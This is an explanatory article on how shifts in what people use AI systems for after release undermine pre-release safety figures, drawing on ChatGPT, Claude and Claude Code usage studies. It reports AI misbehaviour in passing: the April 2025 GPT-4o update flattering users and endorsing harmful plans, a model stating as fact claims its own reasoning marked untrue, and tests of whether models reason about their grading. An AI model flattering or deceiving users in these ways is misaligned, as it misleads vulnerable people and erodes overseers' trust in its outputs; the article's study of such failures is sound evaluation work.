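# How the uses of AI systems change after release, and what this means for safety testing

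## Usage mix and measured safety

A general-purpose AI system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes instructions in ordinary language and will attempt almost any task. The same model can draft a contract, talk someone through a break-up, or spend hours repairing software. Before release, the developer runs a *pre-deployment evaluation*, in which testers give the model questions and tasks and count how often it does something harmful or wrong. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, describe such evaluations as common and valuable, but note that most take place in controlled settings, which miss much of what happens in real use.

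People change what they use a model for, which is part of what pre-release safety tests miss. A safety figure from these tests describes the uses that testers sampled. If people later take up other uses, the figure can be badly wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a driver makes 90% of her trips on motorways and 10% on city streets. That split is her *usage mix*. Each kind of use is a *stratum* (plural *strata*), so motorway trips are one stratum and city trips another. Each stratum has its own share of the total and its own *failure rate*, which is the share of its uses that end in some defined harm, here a collision. The manufacturer's road tests before the car went on sale correspond to the pre-deployment evaluation. Now she takes a job in the city centre and the split reverses. This change is *usage drift*, and if she has more collisions afterwards, it is a more likely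 cause than a fault in the car.

### The overall failure rate

To find a system's overall failure rate, R, multiply each stratum's share of use, w, by its failure rate, p, and add up the results:

R = Σ wᵢpᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The shares sum to 1. Take an invented system with two strata. Chat fails once in 100,000 uses. Agent tasks, in which the system works through many steps with tools and little human input in between, fail once in 1,000. At release 95% of use is chat, and a year later 60% is. Per million uses:

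| Stratum | Failure rate | Uses at release | Failures at release | Uses a year later | Failures a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 in 100,000 | 950,000 | 9.5 | 600,000 | 6 |
| Agent tasks | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 400,000 | 400 |
| All use | | 1,000,000 | 59.5 | 1,000,000 | 406 |

R has risen nearly sevenfold, from about 0.006% to 0.041%, even though chat and each agent task are exactly as safe as before. A developer who measured both strata perfectly and published 0.006% was right on the day of release.

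The size of the jump depends on the gap between the strata's failure rates. Moving a share d of all use from chat to agent tasks changes R by d × (p₂ − p₁), which here is 0.35 × 0.00099, or about 0.035 percentage points. If both strata had the same failure rate, changing the mix would not change R. A small stratum can also account for most failures. At release, agent tasks make up 5% of use and 84% of the failures.

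The formula counts every failure alike, whether it is a rude reply or a deleted database, so evaluators usually keep a separate R for each kind of harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT use of GPT-5.4, the study measured 3.7 cases of unsafe assistance with self-harm and 322 cases of the model stating as fact something it had marked as untrue in its own reasoning.

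Real systems do have strata that differ this much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sorted 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by subject. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential: signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or with moral judgements and personal decisions handed over to the machine. Software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations showed moderate or severe signs. For relationships and lifestyle the rate was about 8%. By the formula, if ten percentage points of all use moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 points. (The study mostly measured potential for harm, since transcripts seldom reveal what a user did next.)

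Measured accuracy also depends on the usage mix. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the assumed shares of two sets of reading-comprehension questions, on which the older model GPT-4o scored about 91% and 55%. A plain weighted average gives 87% correct if nine in ten questions come from the easier set, and 59% if nine in ten come from the harder one. The weights were illustrative, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out; nobody had measured how often real users ask either kind of question.

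In OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, let the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. The forecast therefore combines the new model's failure rates with the old model's usage mix, and the researchers describe it as conditional on the traffic they sampled. For GPT-5.4, the outdated mix caused limited error. They estimate that without the other flaws in the simulation, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual forecast was off by a factor of 21, mainly, they think, because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The limited effect of the outdated mix is somewhat reassuring, but the models came out only months apart, and the traffic excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers warn against taking the result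 as evidence that the forecasts are robust to a sudden change in what models can do.

### Four kinds of change

An overall failure rate can move for four reasons, which people often confuse.

The simplest change in usage is a shift in shares among strata that testers already know. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The six subjects with the highest rates of disempowerment potential all gained share over that year. When only the shares change, a developer can update its overall failure rate without a new test by recalculating it with the new shares. This requires a measured failure rate for each stratum and an estimate of the new shares, which the developer could get by classifying a sample of conversations.

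Behaviour can also change inside a stratum. For example, people may still ask for relationship advice but in longer sessions, or they may ask what to do instead of what to consider. Experience alone can cause this. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that clinicians and members of the public keep adapting their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model. Behaviour probably changed in this way in the rated Claude conversations. Disempowerment potential rose within the high-risk subjects as well as across the whole sample, so the shift in shares cannot explain all of the increase. More users also showed signs of vulnerability. Users may have grown more willing to confide, or a different set of people may have begun leaving ratings. New Claude models released in May 2025 may also have played a part, though the rise took months and was not a sudden jump at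 the release. Sharma and colleagues decline to pick a single cause, which seems right on this evidence.

Whether a change in usage counts as a shift in shares depends on how finely the strata are divided. If relationship advice is split into short and long sessions, for example, a move towards long sessions is a shift in shares rather than a change within one stratum.

Usage can also change through a *new stratum*, a kind of use that was absent or too rare to sample when the system was tested. During the Covid-19 pandemic, AI companies adapted existing software to monitor the distance between people at work. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of a system that controls who enters a company's grounds, which an employer might then use to track attendance or detect whether workers are wearing masks. A test from 2018 would not have included mask detection. Recalculating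 with new usage shares doesn't help, because the formula requires a failure rate for the new use, which nobody has measured. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose two-week trial covers routine debugging and whose users later adopt it for code migrations, which move whole programs to a new language or platform. No amount of debugging data would reveal how the agent handles migrations; only assumptions from outside the trial can put bounds on its failure rate there.

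All three of these are usage drift. A *model change*, by contrast, is an update or a fine-tune (further training on new data) that alters the system itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows the effect of a model change unusually clearly, because the use stayed fixed. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. A year later, Facchini gave the same pitches to one model that was still available under its original name. Its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, the extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

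If w and p are the old shares and failure rates, and w′ and p′ the new ones, the total change splits into two sums:

R′ − R = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)pᵢ + Σ w′ᵢ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ)

The first sum captures the effect of changes in each stratum's share. The second combines the effects of changed behaviour within a stratum and changes to the model, which it cannot separate. A new stratum has no old value of p, so neither sum can be calculated from the old tests.

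Distinguishing usage drift from model change matters because the remedies differ. A model change has a date, and at least the provider knows about it, so Facchini recommends that changes to a model trigger a new audit. Usage drift would never trigger such an audit, because it has no release date and no one person decides on it.

In live systems, it is hard to separate the effects of changing usage from those of changes to the system itself. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates across several releases in the GPT-5 series. The median variation across categories was larger during a single model's time in service than between successive models, but the categories that varied most changed more between models. The variation during one model's time in service may not be due to users alone, because OpenAI was also updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany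 every conversation.

### Why general-purpose models have no declared limits

Aircraft and drugs come with limits on their use. A regulator certifies an aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and a drug's approval covers a stated purpose, patient group and dose. Engineers of self-driving cars similarly define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. If a driver takes a car designed for motorways into city traffic, the earlier tests clearly no longer cover what the car is doing.

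General-purpose models have no comparable boundary. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes their safety intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible applications, each with its own risks. She points out that aviation has no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle across all domains. The lack of a boundary also leaves any published safety figure incomplete. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of the safety claim, and on that view a claim such as "fails once in 100,000 uses" must specify which uses.

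One difficulty with declaring limits for a language model is that developers discover much of what it can do after they have trained it, whereas aircraft designers decide what a plane is for before they build it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes. Developers also don't know in advance what users will type. A statistician can define a probability distribution over every possible input, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that there is no guarantee future conversations will follow it, because each new message depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the surrounding work.

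Declaring even a narrow purpose for an AI system does not ensure that it will be used only for that purpose. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models assigned a specific role would refuse requests outside it. None came close to doing so reliably, although short additions to the prompt helped substantially. Developers' usage policies typically list forbidden uses and allow the rest, without distinguishing the permitted uses that testers have examined from those they have not.

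Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended application, so that nobody has to assess every conceivable task first. This looks workable for a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient notes. It seems harder to apply to a public chatbot, because the developer learns of many applications only after people have invented them, and a strict limit on applications would remove much of what customers pay for.

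### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology law have long used the term "function creep", which *The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) defines in plain terms as the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Koops asks why critics call this "creep" rather than "innovation". Kornweitz replies, in effect, that the expansion is no accident, because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed.

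Koops's question is worth remembering because new uses are often beneficial. Code migration may prove to be a coding agent's most valuable use. A new use can even lower the overall failure rate if it is safer than the uses it displaces. A new use therefore raises the question of whether the existing safety evidence still applies, but it doesn't by itself prove danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to differences between test and deployment in general. It says that some safeguards will remain adequate while others will need further testing or restrictions, and that finding out which requires checking what the earlier evidence covered.

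## Personal advice and companionship on ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version agreed with people far too readily, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI attributed the episode to both a faulty model and a change in what people were asking of ChatGPT, so studying it can help separate the effects of a model change from those of usage drift in a real system.

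### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that training had put too much weight on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so they changed its system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

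The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported at the time. In one, the model praised a user for speaking the truth after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. These reports show that the model could respond this way, but not how often it did.

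The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

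Before release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with direct harm, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, and some said that it felt slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the model because the test results and user data were favourable, a decision it now calls wrong.

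OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

The A/B test failed even though its participants were ordinary users, some of whom presumably wanted the kind of personal advice that later caused concern. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. A test can sample the right uses and still miss a harm if its measure of success rises with the harm. Similarly, in a study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, the people affected at first rated the potentially disempowering conversations positively, according to The Decoder.

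### Model change and usage drift

OpenAI says one of the main lessons of the episode is that people now ask ChatGPT intimate questions, a use the company "didn't see as much even a year ago".

The update was clearly a change to the model, since it had a date and OpenAI could undo it by restoring the old version, without users changing what they asked. Drift in what people use the model for affects how much harm such a change does. Undeserved praise for a spreadsheet wastes some time, but in a conversation about stopping medication it could put someone in hospital. The share of use affected also matters. If an update adds ten percentage points to the rate of harmful agreement in personal advice, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points when advice makes up 1% of use and by 0.3 points when it makes up 3%.

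Sycophancy varies widely between subjects, at least in Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. People also argued with Claude more often when the subject was relationships. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people argued with it and 9% of those where they didn't.

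The change in how people used ChatGPT does little to excuse the lack of a test for sycophancy. OpenAI could have tested for it with questions about essays or business plans, without knowing how many people wanted advice about their marriages. The change in use may explain why nobody treated the omission as urgent.

### Whether personal use grew

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on the usage mix. Automated classifiers labelled a random sample of messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Over about a year, the number of work messages grew 3.4-fold and the number of other messages grew eightfold. Non-work messages grew mostly because existing users sent more of them the longer they stayed, and less because new users had different interests.

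Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of use continued to fall steadily through December 2025. Some of that fall may be work moving elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which is regularly updated, leaves out company accounts and Codex, so an employee who switches to a company account lowers the measured work share even if they ask for no more advice than before. This makes little difference to a tester, because the mix of uses on the consumer product has changed either way.

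However, "not for work" is a very broad category that includes recipes and homework. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives narrower figures from the same research: 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Each figure is a single share, so it can't show whether that use rose. The data therefore show a broad move towards personal use and are consistent with OpenAI's more specific claim about deeply personal advice, but they don't prove it.

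OpenAI's remark could be true even if the mix of uses hadn't changed. The growth figures imply that total messages grew nearly sixfold in a year, and any use with a fixed share would have grown just as fast. Staff who saw six times as many conversations about divorce could fairly say they hadn't seen as much of it before. A 1.9% share of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million.

### Why the estimates disagree

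The figure for Claude was also low, at 2.9% of conversations in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The study counted conversations as affective if an emotional or psychological need had brought the person to Claude, such as a wish for coaching, counselling or company. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those in which people wanted stories or other content written, and kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages.

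A 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, by contrast, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. These uses also appear more common when researchers count people rather than messages. In the trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), 28.5% of participants said they had used a companion chatbot before the trial.

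| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on consumer ChatGPT plans | 1.9% on relationships and personal reflection |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations, adults only | 2.9% affective; under 0.5% companionship and role-play |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% seeking personal guidance |
| Fang and colleagues | Participants in a chatbot trial | 28.5% had used a companion chatbot |

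Much of the gap arises because some studies count messages and others count people. Someone who sends 200 messages in a month, two of them about a break-up, adds very little to the share of messages about personal advice but counts in full in a survey that asks who has ever sought advice. The effect appears even within a single dataset. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

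The studies also cover different people. Claude is for adults, and OpenAI (2026) publishes usage data that excludes users who declare an age under 18 and those who have opted out of having their conversations used for training. The 28.5% figure is for apps built for companionship, which data from ChatGPT and Claude can't capture. People who volunteer for a month of daily chatbot use may also have tried more of those apps than most people. The *Harvard Business Review* ranking came from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people probably write more readily about confiding in an AI than about having it correct a cover letter.

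The remaining differences between estimates come from definitions. Anthropic reported 2.9% in 2025 and 6% in 2026, but the later study counted anyone asking what to do in their personal life, including about money and careers, so the figures don't show that this use doubled. OpenAI classifies 11% of ChatGPT use as "expressing", a category that includes play and exploration as well as personal reflection.

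The share of messages is the right weight for calculating a failure rate per message, but it is a bad guide to how many people a fault can reach. A count of people gives a closer estimate.

### Heavy users

Averages also hide how unevenly emotional use is spread among users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affectionate language or distress at losing access. They focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most people almost never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the months of the study, emotional use stayed level or fell for most heavy users but rose for a small group.

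In a separate sample, most of the signs were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. If that holds generally, a developer can change how people use its system by adding a voice feature. But part of the difference may be that people who want company choose to speak.

Fang and colleagues ran their randomised trial with the same OpenAI team to look for effects on well-being. They asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

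Trial participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk longer, and the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The researchers did assign conversation topics. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who chose freely, and both differences faded with longer daily use. On this evidence, "personal conversation" may be too broad a category for predicting harm, and testers would want to divide it by how long and how often people talk.

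### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the use

People have confided in chatbots for about as long as chatbots have existed. In the 1960s they confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning their statements into questions. Replika and Character.AI later built businesses on artificial companions. Fang and colleagues recount that, by the time of the trial, Character.AI was handling about 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of the volume of Google Search, and people were spending about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Earlier research had found emotional dependence among Replika's users.

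OpenAI researchers came close to describing the April fault in advance. In a study released by March 2025, Phang and colleagues warned that an AI might exploit social cues, including sycophancy, to raise its ratings from users. The kind of use and the mechanism were therefore known, but the scale was harder to predict. ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 700 million by July, and most of them hadn't come to it for companionship.

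### The tests OpenAI added

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress or reliance. The last column below applies these estimates to the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
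| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs, and one person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain because the signs are rare. Among 100,000 users, 0.07% is 70 people, and a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would add about 100 false cases. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any product with this many users will reach many people who are already ill.

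OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report that accompanied the model, gives results on the new tests for two versions of GPT-5. The version released in August, before the tests existed, gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. The October version, which OpenAI had trained with help from more than 170 clinicians, gave acceptable answers in 98% and 93%.

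OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models were handling badly, which partly explains why the August scores were so low and probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found a smaller gain, with 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They were comparing with an older model, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

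By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's review before deployment included both tests, which cover the kind of use that had surprised the company in April.

Conversations that become dangerous only gradually, over hours or weeks, are a harder problem. OpenAI had already listed long conversations as one area where its safeguards needed strengthening. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI says a later safeguard for risks that emerge over time concentrates on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out users slowly becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

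OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also includes tests that have little to do with companionship. They check whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations and whether it reasons about how it will be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution would apply to a good score on emotional reliance.

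### The lawsuits

In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their representatives, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies to demand stronger safeguards and more testing. The recipients included makers of general assistants as well as Character.ai and Replika, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. By February 2026, according to OpenAI, a court had combined several of the private cases into a single proceeding. The company asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

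Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when the Florida Attorney General filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June. The case includes the GPT-4o episode. According to PPC Land's summary, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission about overly supportive answers and presents sycophancy as a designed feature of the model. OpenAI has described the sycophancy as an unintended result of several changes acting together. Both accounts could be partly right, since the company chose to train on users' approval but did not intend all the effects.

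OpenAI replied, in a statement carried by Radio Royal, that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. It said its models had repeatedly encouraged people to seek real-world support. Later in June, Fortune (2026) reported an investigation by several states. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details, but none had replied by the time of the report. In response, OpenAI pointed to its protections for children and to safeguards that direct people in difficult situations to help outside the chatbot.

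## The move from chat to agents

In a chat, the model only writes text, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent can also open files, run programs and send messages. People have given agents more of this work since early 2025, according to usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI, although growth has been less steady than the headline figures suggest.

### Delegation in chat and through the API

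The longest public record is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025. For each report, a Claude model reads a sample of conversations and matches each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do at work. It also classifies how the person works with Claude. In *automation*, the person either hands over a task with little discussion, which the reports call "directive" use, or comes back only to give feedback on the result. In *augmentation*, the person learns something from Claude, has it check their work or develops a piece of work with it.

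*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied a million conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Directive use had risen from 27% to 39% of conversations in about eight months, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface), 77% of uses followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai.

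The 77% figure measures delegation, which is broader than agent use. A company's program might send Claude ten thousand invoices and ask for the total on each. That is fully automated, but Claude handles each request in a single step and changes nothing outside its reply.

The size of the August rise also depends on the classifier. Anthropic had switched to a newer model, and when Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the old one, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly with the old classifier. It also rose across a wide range of occupations, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the change.

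Three months later, collaborative use had recovered. The January 2026 edition, by Anthropic (2026), gives these shares of Claude.ai conversations:

| Data from | Directive use | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January. Three measurements are weak evidence for a trend, though, and the next one didn't strengthen it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its March edition that augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February and that automation fell sharply in API traffic. Some of the API fall may be due to Claude Code, Anthropic's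 coding agent, which by then accounted for a large share of the sampled requests. A session in which someone types instructions would look more collaborative than a program processing invoices.

The same edition shows use of Claude.ai spreading across more tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in the week of 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to coding work moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Personal use also rose from 35% to 42% of conversations as more casual users signed up, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

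This migration makes chat data misleading when used alone. If the people who delegate most move to Claude Code, the remaining Claude.ai conversations will look more collaborative even though nobody has changed how they work. This could explain some of the November rebound, but probably not most of it, since the rebound appeared across many occupations.

### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

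Claude Code can read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, offers similar abilities to people who don't program. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic rebuilt its data pipeline to handle long agent tasks and compared Claude Code sessions with conversations in chat and Cowork. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher.

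Average autonomy is a weighted sum, like the overall failure rate, so the gap between two products can be split the same way. About one third of the gap, or 0.12 points, came from a different mix of outputs. Building a website leaves more to Claude's judgement than translating a document does, so a product used for more websites and fewer translations will score higher. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared.

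The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. People asked for much the same things in Claude Code as in chat or Cowork, but the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a post, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others. But among conversations on the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the gap may also come from the users, since people who like to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code. The 0.37-point gap compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. Cowork is also an agent, so the gap between Claude Code and chat alone is probably wider.

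Suppose a developer tests how often Claude invents quotations in blog posts by asking for posts in chat, and finds an invented quotation in 10% of drafts. If a person who goes through 13 rounds with Claude notices and removes three out of four of these quotations, 2.5% of finished posts from chat contain one. For the same model and the same kind of post, the figure is 10% if someone sends one prompt to Claude Code and publishes the result unread.

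Recalculating the developer's overall figure with the new shares would close only the third of the gap that comes from the mix of outputs. The other two thirds come from a change in the failure rate for blog posts. To measure the new rate, the tester would have to run the task as people do in Claude Code, from one prompt to a finished file.

A chat test also leaves out the steps that an agent takes along the way, such as searching folders, choosing sources or overwriting an earlier draft. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic found that each prompt in Claude Code set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If each action has an independent chance p of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in n actions is

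1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each action, independently of the others, its chance of making at least one is about 1% over ten actions and 9.5% over a hundred. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes aren't independent and an agent can notice and repair some of its own. But a tester who grades single replies won't see mistakes accumulate or the agent repair them.

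### How a coding tool became a general one

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), says the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Anthropic built Cowork in response.

Anthropic's later post, *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), adds that many of these users weren't developers. People who had never opened a terminal, the text window in which Claude Code first ran, were using the tool to organise folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Anthropic says this surprised the company.

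Some outsiders were less surprised. The programmer Simon Willison had been saying for some time that Claude Code was a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Willison (2026) explains in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that Claude Code can help with anything a computer can do by running code or commands, which is nearly everything. The range of possible uses was therefore clear from the design, but not which of them people would take up, or how fast.

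The uses of Claude Code changed within seven months, according to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, use grew fastest among people who seemed to work in management, sales and law. The study covered only interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts. It excluded automated runs, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably the least supervised.

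The failure rate can change when new users arrive. The study rated how well each person seemed to understand their task. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%. Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs had verified successes in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. So a lawyer who knows exactly what a script must check may do nearly as well as a programmer, but a test with expert users could greatly overestimate how often beginners will succeed.

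Anthropic said it released Cowork early "because we want to learn what people use it for". In a sample of 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026, 33.4% were business operations, such as pulling scattered updates into one report, and 16.4% were content and copywriting. Only 8.7% were software development, the original purpose of Claude Code, so a test limited to that purpose would have covered less than a tenth of these sessions. The sample included only organisations' accounts, and Anthropic had no separate categories for marketing, finance or personnel work, which partly explains the large share for business operations.

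Chat and agent use have since become harder to tell apart. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) began making everything Cowork does available from any conversation on its Pro and Max plans, without the user choosing a mode. A user who asks a question about a spreadsheet can now have the system edit it in the same conversation. A developer will no longer be able to measure how much of its traffic is agent use by counting sessions by product.

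### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked between receiving an instruction and stopping. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models alone can't explain it. Users may have come to trust the tool more or begun giving it more ambitious work, and Anthropic was improving the product.

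The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. Even the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and beginners attempt less. The extra autonomy was concentrated in a tiny share of use, which a random sample can easily miss. A sample of 500 turns has about a 61% chance of containing none of the longest 0.1%.

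People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions that share passes 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, a few months after release, the same person can be supervising the same model quite differently on the same kind of work.

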